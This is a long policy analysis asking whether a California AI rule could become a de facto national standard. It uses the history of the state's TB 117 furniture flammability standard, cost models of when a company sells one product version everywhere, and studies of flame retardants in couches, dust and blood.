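# Could a large state's product standard become a de facto national rule for AI? California's Technical Bulletin 117 as precedent

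## What Technical Bulletin 117 was, and what a comparable rule for AI would be

California Technical Bulletin 117, or TB 117, was a flammability standard for the materials inside upholstered furniture, written by a small state agency. From October 1975, it required the foam filling in sofas sold for use in California to pass a test with a small flame. No other state had a rule of this kind, but for nearly forty years many manufacturers built furniture to the California standard for customers across the country.

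California's AI rules may now be following a similar path. According to Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026), US AI companies will probably treat them as a national standard, even as the White House tries to rein in state regulation. Whether that forecast is right depends on what leads a company to follow one state's requirement in states that never imposed it. TB 117 is a good case for studying this because companies faced few other legal pressures. No other state copied the rule, and Congress enacted nothing like it until 2020.

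### The statute and the bureau

In March 1972, John Burton and Willie Brown, two State Assembly members from San Francisco, introduced Assembly Bill 2165 (AB 2165). The toxicologist David Volz searched the public record but could not establish why they wrote it (*A Proposal to Permanently Ban Flame Retardant Chemicals*, 2025). The bill's key provision was a 141-word amendment to the state's Business and Professions Code that required all upholstered furniture sold by a manufacturer or wholesaler for use in California to be "fire retardant" and to carry a label.

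The amendment set the ban on sale and its starting date, 1 October 1975, but left all the technical requirements, including how well a sofa should resist fire, to the agency. It defined "fire retardant" as "a product that meets the regulations adopted by the bureau". Judge Wilkins (1977) quoted this definition in *Upholstered Furniture Action Council v. California Bureau of Home Furnishings*, a federal case in which furniture makers challenged the law and lost. A second law, passed in 1975, let the head of the agency exempt articles that posed no serious fire hazard.

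That agency was the Bureau of Home Furnishings, a division of the state's Department of Consumer Affairs. It regulated furniture, bedding and thermal insulation sold in California (California Department of Consumer Affairs, *Program Descriptions*, 2010). It has changed its name more than once. In 2009 the state merged it with the bureau for appliance repair, and it is now the Bureau of Household Goods and Services. The bureau writes its standards as numbered technical bulletins and gives them legal force by adopting them as regulations. Its inspectors took furniture from shops for testing. *Correlation Study of Small Scale Furniture Mock-Up Smoldering Tests* (Damant, McCormack and Claire, 1987) used 100 pieces that inspectors had sampled at random from the California retail market. Penalties ranged from a citation and a fine to a halt to the product's sale in the state, according to Home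 Furnishings Business' *Flash Points*.

### The test

TB 117 applied to each part of a sofa separately. Its best-known requirement was the flame test for foam, which the California Bureau of Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation's *Technical Bulletin 117* (2000) describes in enough detail to repeat.

A technician cuts the foam into strips 12 inches long, 3 inches wide and half an inch thick, and hangs each strip vertically in a cabinet with its lower end three-quarters of an inch above a gas burner. The technician applies a flame an inch and a half high to the bottom edge for 12 seconds, then puts the burner out and measures the length of strip that the fire destroyed (the char length), how long the strip kept flaming, and how long it glowed after that. To pass, the strips must average no more than 6 inches of char, with none above 8. They must stop flaming within 5 seconds on average,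 with none taking more than 10, and the glow must last no more than 15 seconds on average. The laboratory tests five strips fresh and five more after a day in an oven at 104°C. If one strip in a set of five fails, the laboratory tests another five; if two fail, the foam fails.

Foam could therefore catch fire, lose half its length and still pass if it went out soon after the flame was removed. The test used bare foam, although in a house the flame would normally reach the fabric cover first.

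These numbers were stable for a long time. The earlier edition that Damant and colleagues appended to their 1987 study has the same flame test and limits, and the California Legislature traced the 12-second exposure to the 1975 original in its 2014 findings.

Technical Bulletin 117 included several cigarette tests in addition to the flame test. For foam, the technician set two blocks at a right angle to imitate the crevice between seat and back, covered them in a standard cotton velvet, and laid a lit cigarette in the crevice under a scrap of bedsheet. The foam passed if, in each of three trials, more than 80 percent of its weight had not smouldered. Cotton and other fibre fillings had a simpler test, which they passed if the char extended no more than 2 inches from the cigarette in any direction. Cover fabrics had to meet an older federal standard for how fast a textile burns.

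The compulsory component tests used the same velvet in every laboratory, so they never tested a sofa's own fabric together with its own filling. The bureau's first regulations also included a test of upholstered furniture itself, due to take effect in October 1977, but Wilkins records that the bureau postponed it because it did not believe the industry could yet comply. By 1978 that kind of test was voluntary under a separate bulletin, TB 116, which bound only manufacturers who labelled their furniture as meeting it.

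### Why makers treated the foam

A product standard is a legal requirement that a product must meet before anyone may sell it in a given place. TB 117 was a performance standard, a type of product standard that sets a test and lets the manufacturer choose how to pass it. The California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2013), which proposed the replacement for TB 117, explains that the bureau's standards do not prescribe materials or manufacturing methods and that manufacturers alone decide which fabrics, fillings and treatments to use.

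Furniture makers could choose how to meet the standard, but the design of the test ruled out most of the options. Polyurethane foam is cheap to shape and comfortable to sit on, but it burns easily. A layer of fire-resistant material beneath the cover can protect it. However, the test hung a bare strip of foam over a burner, so neither that layer nor a thicker or less flammable upholstery fabric could help the foam pass. A maker that wanted to keep using ordinary solid foam had to change something in the foam itself.

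Manufacturers met TB 117 with flame retardants, chemicals added to a material to resist or slow burning. TB 117 did not mandate them, but manufacturers found them the most effective and cost-effective way to comply, according to *Proposed California Regulations Discourage Use of Flame Retardant Chemicals*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Manufacturers usually used pentaBDE, a brominated mixture, from 1975 until the mid-2000s, and a group of phosphorus-based compounds after that.

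Cost also governed the dose. *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture*, a study of British furniture, points out that flame retardants cost considerably more than the foam they protect, so that makers are unlikely to add more than the regulatory test demands. Britain's test differs from California's, but the incentive is the same. A maker adds chemical until the strip passes and then stops, whether or not that amount does any good in a burning living room. (Later fire tests gave strong reason to think that it did not.)

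After California dropped the open-flame requirement in 2013, manufacturers could use barrier layers instead of chemicals, as Volz explained in an interview with Bernstein (2025) in *Toxic comeback looms for upholstered furniture*. The statute still used the words "fire retardant" and only the test had changed, which is some evidence that the test had driven manufacturers' choice.

### Five dates

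The dates up to January 2020 come from Chemical Insights' *Fire Regulations and Flame Retardant Usage Trends* and Volz. The federal dates come from law firm summaries, Foley & Lardner's *CPSC’s New Standard on the Flammability of Upholstered Furniture Now Effective* (2021) and Hunton's *CPSC Proposes Clarifications for New Furniture Flammability Regulation*.

- 1972: California passes AB 2165, which requires upholstered furniture to be fire retardant.
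- 1975: TB 117 takes effect, with its 12-second flame test for foam.
- 2013: California replaces it with TB 117-2013, a smouldering-cigarette test, compulsory from January 2015.
- 2020: California bans new furniture with more than 1,000 parts per million of flame retardant (January); Congress orders the adoption of TB 117-2013 as a federal standard (December).
- 2021: From 25 June, upholstered furniture throughout the United States must meet TB 117-2013.

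### Two ways for a rule to spread

The chronology shows two ways a state's rule can spread. A de facto national rule is legally binding in one state, but companies choose to follow it nationwide because that is cheaper or safer for them. A rule spreads de jure when other states or Congress adopt it as their own law.

TB 117 became a de facto standard outside California. The statute covered only furniture for use in California, so it did not apply to a sofa shipped from a factory in North Carolina to a shop in Ohio. Yet *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* reports that many manufacturers built everything they sold in the United States to the standard rather than run separate product streams. Volz gives the same reason, that a single product simplified manufacture and distribution, though he offers no cost figures. This outcome was not obvious in 1977,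 when Wilkins and his two fellow judges expected the law to cause some manufacturers to carry separate inventories for California and everywhere else.

California also tried to make its rule binding nationwide. In May 1977 the chief of the bureau petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for dangerous consumer goods, to adopt the state's regulation as the national standard. CPSC (1978) reported that its staff had "numerous technical objections", chiefly that California required tests of components only. The petition did not lead to a national standard. In 2020 Congress put a California furniture standard into federal law, but by then the state had abandoned the flame test, so CPSC's *Standard for the Flammability of Upholstered Furniture* (2021) adopts the cigarette test of TB 117-2013. The rule that companies followed nationwide by choice therefore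 used a different test from the one Congress made binding, and evidence about one does not apply to the other.

Volz also sees a possible influence abroad, because Britain and Ireland adopted furniture fire rules in 1988, after California. The timing alone doesn't show that California influenced them, and rising fire deaths gave Britain its own reason to act.

TB 117 fits the claim of a de facto national rule more closely than car emissions do, because federal law has long let other states adopt California's emission standards, so some of their spread was de jure. Even so, writers on AI policy who want a precedent for California's influence usually cite car emissions and privacy law. For example, Ho (2026), a lawyer writing on his blog, cites both and argues that companies comply because a compliance programme for California costs less than losing a state of 40 million people. This accounts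 for compliance within California, but not for why a company would follow the same rules in Ohio, as a de facto national rule requires.

### What an AI counterpart would have to contain

The AI systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more computing power than a threshold set in law. General-purpose models can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions. The company that trains a frontier model is called a frontier developer.

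A developer trains a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of numerical parameters and repeatedly adjusting the parameters until the network performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For many language models, it is commonly estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the 10²⁶ threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI statute. Compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and it appeals to lawmakers because the developer can calculate it before training ends.

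Deployment comes after training, when the developer makes the model available in an app, through a paid connection for other companies' software, or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download.

Taking TB 117 apart gives five pieces that an AI counterpart would need too.

1. A covered product. For furniture this was anything upholstered, minus the exemptions. For AI it would be the frontier model, with the compute threshold keeping smaller models out.
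2. A test, specified closely enough that two laboratories would get the same answer. TB 117 goes as far as naming the brand of test gas and the humidity of the room.
3. A pass mark, such as 6 inches of char.
4. An enforcer that can get hold of the product and check it.
5. A condition of sale: a product that fails stays off the state's market.

Suppose California barred companies from offering a frontier model to users in the state unless the model gave usable help on fewer than five of 500 fixed requests for assistance with making a biological weapon. A developer might pass by leaving the relevant biology out of the training data, training the model to refuse, or placing a separate filter between the model and the user. Because this would be a performance standard, the developer could choose the method, and the furniture makers' behaviour suggests it would choose the cheapest one that passed.

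The pass mark is probably the hardest part to supply. Researchers have plenty of tests for dangerous abilities, but it is harder to set a score below which a model may be sold. The 2025 statute requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but sets no such score.

A rule that applied only to sales would leave a gap for AI that it did not leave for furniture. Deploying a model to customers is the closest equivalent to selling a sofa, but a developer can also use a model inside the company, to write software or do research, without offering it to anyone. The rule would not cover that internal use.

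The stage at which the developer met the test would also matter. If it left the biology out of the training data, every copy of that model would have the same gap, much as every cushion from a treated batch of foam contained the chemical. A filter added at deployment is easier to confine to one state, because the developer could switch it on for users in California and leave it off for users in Texas.

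## Theory: when a company sells one version everywhere

The theory of how one place's strict rules spread began with California. Much of it depends on how easily a company can confine a change to the place that requires it.

### The California effect and the Brussels effect

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up* for the movement of consumer and environmental rules toward those of stricter jurisdictions. He argued that a large, rich market with strict rules could lead other places to tighten theirs, and his main example was car emissions. Critics of free trade expected the opposite, a race to the bottom in which governments loosen their rules to attract business.

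Josephson points out in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* that the term "California effect" covers both de jure and de facto spread. Vogel's account of cars is largely about other governments copying the law, so it explains less about why a company would follow a standard where the law doesn't require it.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that EU rules can become global rules through market forces alone, without treaties or threats. Companies often dislike the rules but comply because losing European customers would cost them more, and many then find it simpler to work the same way everywhere. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford criticizes earlier work on the California effect for not going beyond anecdotes and individual examples, and sets out five conditions for the effect to occur.

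### Five conditions

The jurisdiction's market must be large relative to the other places where a company could sell, and relative to the cost of adjusting to the rule. Bradford notes that an EU rule on recyclable car parts had little influence on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but did influence Japanese and Korean carmakers.

It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write a workable rule and the power to punish companies that ignore it, as a last resort by barring them from the market. Bradford thought several fast-growing Asian economies still lacked this capacity. The furniture case suggests that a small agency can be enough if the test is cheap and the product is easy to obtain.

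The government must also have a political preference for strict rules. Companies tend to follow the strictest rule because a product that meets it usually meets the laxer ones too. Bradford adds a complication that matters when several states legislate at once. If two governments are each stricter on a different point, a company that cannot separate its markets may end up following a combination stricter than either asked for.

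The target of the rule must be unable to move away, which Bradford calls inelasticity. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital and the registrations of companies and ships can move. In Josephson's AI example, a California rule on models trained in the state would be easy to escape, since in 2022 Google listed no data centres in California but had two just across the border in Nevada. A rule on models offered to Californians is much harder to escape, because it would still apply if the developer moved its computers elsewhere.

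The last condition is non-divisibility, which means the company cannot separate its production for the strict market from the rest, or would lose money by doing so. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives legal, technical and economic versions. In the legal version, two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the strictest competition authority decides for everyone. In the technical version, a company is unable to split its service by market. In the economic version, it could make two versions of its product, but a single long production run is cheaper.

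Bradford calls all five conditions necessary and, in the 2021 interview, "cumulative". The first four explain why a company obeys the rule inside the jurisdiction, but only the fifth, non-divisibility, explains why it also obeys the rule elsewhere. Bradford says this condition "does the most analytical work". Ho's argument does not include it.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) add a requirement that is only implicit in Bradford's list, that the same companies must sell in both places. EU chemicals law spread widely because the chemical industry is global, while EU metals rules did not, because metal firms mostly sell within their own region. Frontier AI looks more like chemicals because a few developers serve most markets. Siegmann and Anderljung also think that a small number of large firms can more easily settle on the same way of complying.

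### The company's two decisions

Most of these conditions, such as having a large market, are matters of degree, which makes them hard to apply. Siegmann and Anderljung get further by asking whether a company would stay in the market and, if so, how many versions it would make. A simplified form of their comparison needs only four quantities.

Suppose a company sells Q units a year nationwide, with a share s of them in the strict state. Complying adds c dollars to the cost of each unit. Running a second version, so the other states can keep getting the old product, costs F dollars a year.

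The company stays in the state if its profit there exceeds the cost of complying. That cost includes the cost of designing the compliant product, the extra cost of the units sold in the state (s × Q × c), and any extra cost the rule leads the company to take on elsewhere.

If it stays, it has to decide what to sell in the other states. Selling the compliant version everywhere means paying c on the (1 − s) × Q units that no law required it to change. Keeping two versions avoids that cost but adds F. So the company sells one version everywhere when

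(1 − s) × Q × c < F

The inequality does not include the design cost or the cost of the units sold in the state because the company has to pay both whether it sells one version or two.

F includes a second production line, a second stock, separate testing and paperwork, and the expected cost of sending the wrong version into the strict state. It also includes harm to the company's reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung mention that Nestlé was criticized for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and they think AI companies may be especially exposed to complaints about double standards because they face a critical press and have outspoken employees.

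The full comparison also accounts for how buyers elsewhere see the compliant product. If they like it less, c includes the lost revenue. If they take compliance as a sign of quality, c falls and may become negative. The company would then sell one version everywhere even if running a second version cost nothing.

### A furniture example

All the numbers here are illustrative. A maker sells a million sofas a year, 12 percent of them in California, close to the state's share of the US population. It earns $150 on each sofa before compliance costs, and a second version would cost $10 million a year.

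| | Complying costs $5 a sofa | Complying costs $30 a sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost on 120,000 sofas sold in California | $0.6 million | $3.6 million |
| Extra cost on 880,000 sofas sold elsewhere | $4.4 million | $26.4 million |
| Yearly cost of a second version | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cheaper choice | One version | Two versions |

California sales bring in $18 million, so the maker stays in the state whether treating the foam costs $5 or $30 a sofa. At $5, it treats all its foam, so sofas sold in Ohio also meet California's standard. At $30, it makes a separate version for California. The maker switches to two versions at about $11.40 a sofa, where treating the sofas sold in other states would cost as much as making a second version.

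The state's market share has very little effect on whether the maker produces one version or two. If only 2 percent of the sofas went to the strict state, the extra cost elsewhere at $5 a sofa would rise from $4.4 million to $4.9 million, and the maker would still prefer one version. Market share does affect whether the maker stays in the state. A state that bought 0.2 percent of the sofas would bring in $300,000 a year, and the maker would rather leave than spend about $5 million to keep it. But if complying cost 10 cents a sofa, or about $100,000 in total, the maker would stay and change every sofa. Even a very small state can therefore set a national standard, as long as its market is large relative to the cost of the rule.

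Smaller makers are also more likely to sell one version, unless F shrinks in proportion to their sales. For a company that sells 50,000 sofas, selling the California version elsewhere adds $1.3 million in costs even at $30 a sofa, and a second production line with its own stock could easily cost more.

Volz gives no cost figures, so the makers' behaviour under TB 117 shows only that making one version for the whole country was cheaper for them than splitting production. It doesn't show how much cheaper, or how much stricter California could have been before that changed.

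### An AI example

Copying a finished model for another customer costs almost nothing, so for AI the extra cost of complying is rarely materials. It is more likely to be lost revenue, because customers elsewhere may pay less for a model that refuses more requests or has less knowledge. The left side of the inequality then becomes a single figure, the revenue the company loses outside the state because of the rule. F becomes the cost of making and maintaining a second model.

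Under the imaginary California rule on help with biological weapons, suppose a company that sells a passing model everywhere loses $200 million a year outside the state, because some biologists there move to a competitor. (These numbers are illustrative too.) If the company can pass the test only by removing the relevant biology from the training data, a second version requires a second training run, which costs $500 million. Losing $200 million is cheaper, so everyone gets the California model. If the company can pass by adjusting a finished model, a California variant might cost only $5 million, so the company would make the variant and keep the $200 million.

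The rule, the pass mark and the loss of revenue are the same in both cases, and only the stage of development at which the company has to make the change differs. For a loss between $5 million and $500 million, that stage determines whether the company sells one version or two. Below $5 million it sells one version in either case, and above $500 million it would pay for the second training run.

Siegmann and Anderljung call the point where two versions of a product separate a fork. A company that forks early, for instance when choosing training data, must do all the later work twice. A late fork may need only some fine-tuning (a short round of further training on specialised data), a filter, or a change to what appears on the screen. When European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla forked late, using a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe while leaving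 cars elsewhere unchanged. Telling customers apart is probably cheap too, because Siegmann and Anderljung expect that a good-faith check, such as looking at a user's internet address, will usually satisfy regulators.

An AI performance standard is less likely to spread as TB 117 did if a company can pass it with a late change, because the company can choose a change that it can confine to California. Furniture makers could not pass the bare-foam test with a late change. The nearest AI equivalent would be to test the model with its filters removed. Even that would not force developers to split off a California version early, since they normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests after the main training run. The clearest exception is a model whose parameters the developer publishes. Anyone in any state can download the same file, so a separate version for California would be hard to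 keep there.

### Josephson's forecasts for California

In 2022, Josephson scored three kinds of California AI rule against Bradford's conditions and gave each a rough probability of producing a de facto California effect. He based the percentages on his own judgement, not on a calculation.

Josephson put a rule based on training data at about 80 percent. The rule would require certain safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. Developers train on text from across the internet, most of which does not reveal where its writer lives, so they could not remove the Californians' share. California also had a new privacy agency, and its voters had recently strengthened the state's privacy law. Training data is used early in development, and Josephson expected companies to avoid training two models on two sets of data.

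The 80 percent figure looks too high. Josephson shows convincingly that no developer could escape such a rule, but not that the rule would give people in Ohio the same safety features. If the rule covered only models offered in California, whether people in Ohio got a feature would depend on what it was. A company could add a filter, for example, for Californians alone. If the rule covered every model trained on Californians' data, wherever the company sold it, it would bind companies in Ohio directly, which would raise legal problems and would not be a de facto effect.

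Josephson gave a rule based on computing power only about 20 percent. Such a rule would require the safety features in any model trained with more than a set number of operations. His main objection is late forking. Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at intervals during training, so a company could offer Californians a snapshot from before the model crossed the threshold and sell the finished model everywhere else, without paying for a second training run. He also saw no public demand for such a rule, and found no serious discussion of regulating models by size in about an hour of searching.

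The snapshot idea probably understates F. An early snapshot is a weaker model, and it would need its own fine-tuning and testing before anyone could sell it. Californians could also switch to a competitor that complied and offered its full model. The revenue lost to that competitor is part of the cost of running two versions, and it could be the largest part in a market where customers switch to whichever model is best.

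Josephson again estimated about 80 percent for a California law modelled on the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI. He relied heavily on Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis of the European proposal and added that similar rules in two large markets would reinforce each other.

### Which EU rules would spread

Siegmann and Anderljung assessed the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act use by use, and did not expect it to spread as a whole. Their forecasts for de facto spread follow the inequality's logic fairly closely.

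| Use of AI | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products already under EU safety law | Likely | Device makers tend to build one product for the world, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Depends on whether the Act covers them and whether complying changes their training |
| Hiring, firing and allocating work | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers see compliance as a gain in quality |
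| Legal software and biometric identification | Perhaps | Buyers of sensitive systems may want the strictest standard |
| Credit scoring, policing, schools and utilities | Unlikely | Suppliers and rules are already national or regional |
| Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot | Weak effect | A company can add a line of text for European users only |

Whether a rule spreads depends on what it requires as well as on how the AI is used. Siegmann and Anderljung expected rules on the quality of training data to spread, because a company offering separate versions would have to split development early. The exception would be if regulators read the rules as demanding European data, since companies would then have to build separate systems anyway. Human oversight requirements are less likely to spread, because a company needs more overseers as it gains customers. Their example is Facebook,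 which by one estimate employed between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators.

Documentation and risk management are close to the opposite case, because most of the cost is in setting up the process or writing the document, and reusing it elsewhere costs little. This is probably the forecast most relevant to California's 2025 statute, which requires a published safety framework. A company can hardly keep a published document from readers in other states. But the framework may not change the model much, and a promise in it could still apply to only one state.

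### What has changed since 2022

Both papers predate the current laws, and several of their assumptions no longer hold. The Commission's proposal did not cover general-purpose models as such, so Siegmann and Anderljung had to guess whether the final Act would. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with duties for these models and further duties for the most capable ones, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That settles one of the two questions their forecast for general-purpose models depended on. The more important question is still whether complying means changing the main training run.

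They also thought the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter rules than the EU, though they said California might follow Europe's example. California now has its own frontier AI statute, so if a developer follows the same safety practice in all 50 states, the reason may be California's law, the EU's or both. The cause is harder to identify than it was with TB 117, which had no foreign counterpart when it took effect.

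Part of Josephson's case against compute rules was that he could find no political demand for them, but the 2025 statute uses a compute threshold, so that demand did appear. He guessed that the state's Department of Justice would handle enforcement, and its head, the attorney general, does enforce the statute. The snapshot objection also fits this law poorly, because the law's duties fall on the company that trained the model, which could not escape them by selling Californians a weaker copy. By his own method, an estimate of 20 percent now looks too low for a rule of this kind.

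Training costs have changed too. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and California's threshold is more than 300 times higher. Although each operation is now cheaper, a second frontier training run costs far more than it did then, which strengthens the case for one version whenever a rule forces an early fork. Developers now also spend much more on the later stages of training, so a late fork can cost more than the $5 million in the example.

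### Critics who expect a limited effect

Critics mostly accept Bradford's mechanism but doubt that it applies to much of AI. Engler argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022) that the Act would certainly affect AI systems outside Europe, but that this influence would fall short of a Brussels effect, in which the EU sets the world's rules by itself. He made an exception for online platforms such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms serve users in many countries through one connected system. A companion piece, Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, predicted that the Act would "only moderately shape international regulation" beyond such platforms. The inequality implies roughly the same, since a connected platform is expensive to split and most other AI products are easier to adapt.

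*Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, written after the EU adopted the Act, examines the market for AI models and the form of the law, and concludes that talk of a Brussels effect may overestimate the Act's global impact. This conclusion is also a forecast, because the Act was still too new for anyone to measure how companies had responded.

Other critics point out that few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports the view of Ugo Pagallo, of the University of Turin, that the law is a confusing patchwork of product-safety audits, rights tests and voluntary codes. The lack of copying is evidence about de jure spread, but it is weak evidence about how companies behave. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* makes the same distinction, noting that foreign legislatures' adoption of much of the EU's data protection law was not the market mechanism that Bradford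 describes. TB 117 shows that a rule can become a de facto standard even when few governments copy it.

Some statistical evidence also counts against a general California effect, in which other states follow California's lead on everything. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what each state's industry spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". This is weaker evidence about product standards, because pollution spending depends largely on how factories run, and a factory in Ohio does not have to meet California's smokestack rules to sell its goods in California.

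## Product and exposure measurements: how far the furniture rule spread

Furniture allows a more direct test of California's influence on products than pollution-control spending does, because most makers met TB 117 by adding chemicals to the foam, and a laboratory can still find those chemicals many years later. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* describes a couch whose foam was still about 4 percent flame retardant by weight after more than two decades. If makers built to California's standard for the whole country, couches sold in Ohio should contain flame retardants about as often as couches sold in California.

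### Foam from couches and baby products

In *Novel and High Volume Use Flame Retardants in US Couches* (2012), Stapleton, Sharma and colleagues tested foam from 102 couches bought new between 1985 and 2010. Heather Stapleton is a chemist at Duke University. One of her co-authors, Arlene Blum, founded the Green Science Policy Institute, which campaigns against flame retardants in furniture.

The researchers recruited volunteers through email lists, lectures and meetings. Each volunteer cut out up to a cubic inch of foam, wrapped it in foil, and recorded when and where they bought the couch and whether it had a TB 117 label. Chemists at Duke, who did not know which couch a sample came from, extracted the additives with a solvent and identified them by mass spectrometry, which sorts molecules and their fragments by mass. They counted anything below 0.2 milligrams per gram of foam as a trace.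 Deliberate treatment leaves far more. The most common chemical, a chlorinated compound called TDCPP, averaged about 44 milligrams per gram.

Eighty-five percent of the couches contained more than a trace of flame retardant. The table shows how many couches contained each chemical. Five couches appear only in the date columns because their owners bought them online or from a catalogue.

| Found in the foam | Before 2005 | 2005–2010 | California | Other states |
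|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentaBDE | 16 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| TDCPP | 10 | 32 | 10 | 30 |
| Firemaster 550, a commercial mixture | 2 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Other retardants, or two together | 2 | 13 | 3 | 12 |
| A trace or nothing | 11 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 41 | 61 | 24 | 73 |

PentaBDE almost disappeared from new couches in 2005, when its only US manufacturer stopped making it under an agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency. The share of couches with more than a trace of retardant then rose from 73 percent to 93 percent, and TDCPP became the most common retardant. Furniture makers had lost their usual way of passing the test, but they switched chemicals rather than stop treating foam for the other 49 states.

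All but one of the California couches contained a retardant, compared with 81 percent of those from other states. The exception dated from 1989. Most of the gap comes from the older couches. Among couches from before 2005, Stapleton and colleagues found that those from California were more likely to contain a retardant, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). They found no significant difference among those from after 2005.

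The study does not break down the couches by both purchase date and state, but its counts set limits on the share treated outside California. People in other states bought at most 33 of the couches before 2005, and ten of those were untreated, so makers had treated no more than 70 percent. From 2005 onward they bought at least 40, of which four were untreated, so makers had treated at least 90 percent. In this sample, the California standard had spread only partly to other states in its first thirty years, but almost completely by the end of the next six.

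The labels are better evidence of what makers intended. Of the 100 couches with label information, 66 had a label saying they met TB 117. Even if every couch from California or an online seller had one, at least 37 of the 73 couches from other states did too. A maker has no legal reason to certify a couch sold in Ohio to a California standard, so these couches probably came from a single production line for the whole country.

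Forty-one couches is a small sample of twenty years of production, and people on the researchers' email lists may not buy the same couches as everyone else. The chemists measured what was in the foam but did not test how it burned, so a treated couch might still have failed TB 117. Blum's campaigning is a reason for some caution, but the chemists did not know where each sample came from, so bias in the laboratory is unlikely.

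Stapleton and colleagues suggest that the rule had spread less before 2005 because some makers were not building to TB 117 at all, though their study does not establish the reason. Regional firms that sold nothing in California, for example, would have had no reason to follow its rule. Such a long delay is less likely for frontier AI, because the main developers already have customers in California.

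Some of the same researchers had tested 101 baby products in 2011, including nursing pillows, strollers, high chairs and baby carriers, which they treated as juvenile furniture subject to TB 117. According to Stapleton and colleagues, 80 percent contained a flame retardant. That is close to the figure for couches, but it is weak evidence of geographic spread because it doesn't separate products bought in California from the rest. It does show how widely a rule written for upholstered furniture could affect other goods. By 2013 California had exempted several of these products, including strollers and nursing pillows, and the state's Department of Consumer Affairs proposed exempting 17 more because they contained little foam and were unlikely to catch fire.

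### Dust and blood

Measurements of people and their homes show a larger gap between California and other states. In *Elevated House Dust and Serum Concentrations of PBDEs in California*, Zota, Rudel and colleagues (2008) measured PBDEs, the family of brominated chemicals that includes PentaBDE. These chemicals are mixed into foam but don't bond to it, so they escape into house dust. People then swallow the dust or absorb the chemicals through their skin.

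The researchers vacuumed dust from 49 non-smoking homes in northern California. Thirty-nine were in Richmond, a mostly low-income city near two oil refineries, and ten were in the rural community of Bolinas. They compared the results with published studies from elsewhere, including their own earlier study of 120 homes on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, which used the same sampling methods. Median levels of the three main PentaBDE compounds were 4 to 10 times higher in the California homes than in the other North American studies, and about 200 times higher than in Europe.

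Zota and colleagues took their blood data from a 2003–04 federal health survey designed to represent the US population. It had PBDE measurements for 2,040 people, 276 of them Californians. After adjusting for age, sex, income and country of birth, they found an average of 73.0 nanograms of PBDEs per gram of blood fat in California and 38.5 in the rest of the country.

The dust comparison probably overstates the difference between states. Most of the California homes were in a low-income city, and the survey found higher PBDE levels in poorer households, perhaps because older foam crumbles and releases more PBDEs. The blood comparison covers a much larger group, but its Californians came from only four of the state's 58 counties and were not meant to represent the state. Zota and colleagues also did not take the dust and blood samples from the same households. Differences in diet might explain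 some of the gap in blood levels, but would not explain the gap in dust levels.

PBDE levels in people outside California suggest that the furniture rule had effects beyond the state, even though the twofold gap in blood levels between Californians and other Americans looks like evidence against a de facto national rule. *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* reports that Americans had PBDE levels up to ten times those of Europeans, and links this to the heavy use of PentaBDE in foam in the Americas. If manufacturers had sold treated foam only in California, levels in other states should have been closer to European levels. Mattresses also contained PentaBDE, so not all of the exposure came from sofas, but the high levels in other states are hard to explain without a good deal of treated furniture there.

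The blood and couch studies are also more consistent than they first appear. CPSC's *Standard for the Flammability of Residential Upholstered Furniture* (2008) estimates that upholstered furniture lasts 15 to 17 years on average, so blood samples from 2003–04 reflect couches bought since the late 1980s. Among couches from that period, the couch study also found a difference between California and other states, with PentaBDE in 29 percent of the California couches and 12 percent of the others, a gap only slightly wider than the one in blood.

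### Estimates of nationwide compliance

None of these studies was designed to estimate how much furniture outside California met TB 117, so a federal estimate would be useful. The economic annex of CPSC's *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016), in which the agency's staff considered making California's newer standard national, does not include one.

CPSC staff bought and tested chairs in 1996 and estimated that about 90 percent of upholstered furniture met a voluntary standard from the Upholstered Furniture Action Council, the trade group that had sued over California's law in the 1970s. A sofa with untreated foam could pass that standard's smouldering-cigarette test, so the estimate does not measure how many makers were treating foam to pass California's flame test. Neither does the California Department of Consumer Affairs' 2013 estimate that 80 to 85 percent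 of US manufacturers complied with a similar cigarette standard.

The federal government's description of the market suggests that the rule spread less. In its 2008 proposal, CPSC wrote that California furniture was generally similar to furniture in other states, except that the California furniture typically had flame-retardant foam. This is hard to reconcile with the couches from 2005 to 2010, nearly all of which contained a retardant wherever people bought them. The couch study is better evidence for those years because it is based on measurements, though CPSC may have fairly described the older furniture then in people's homes.

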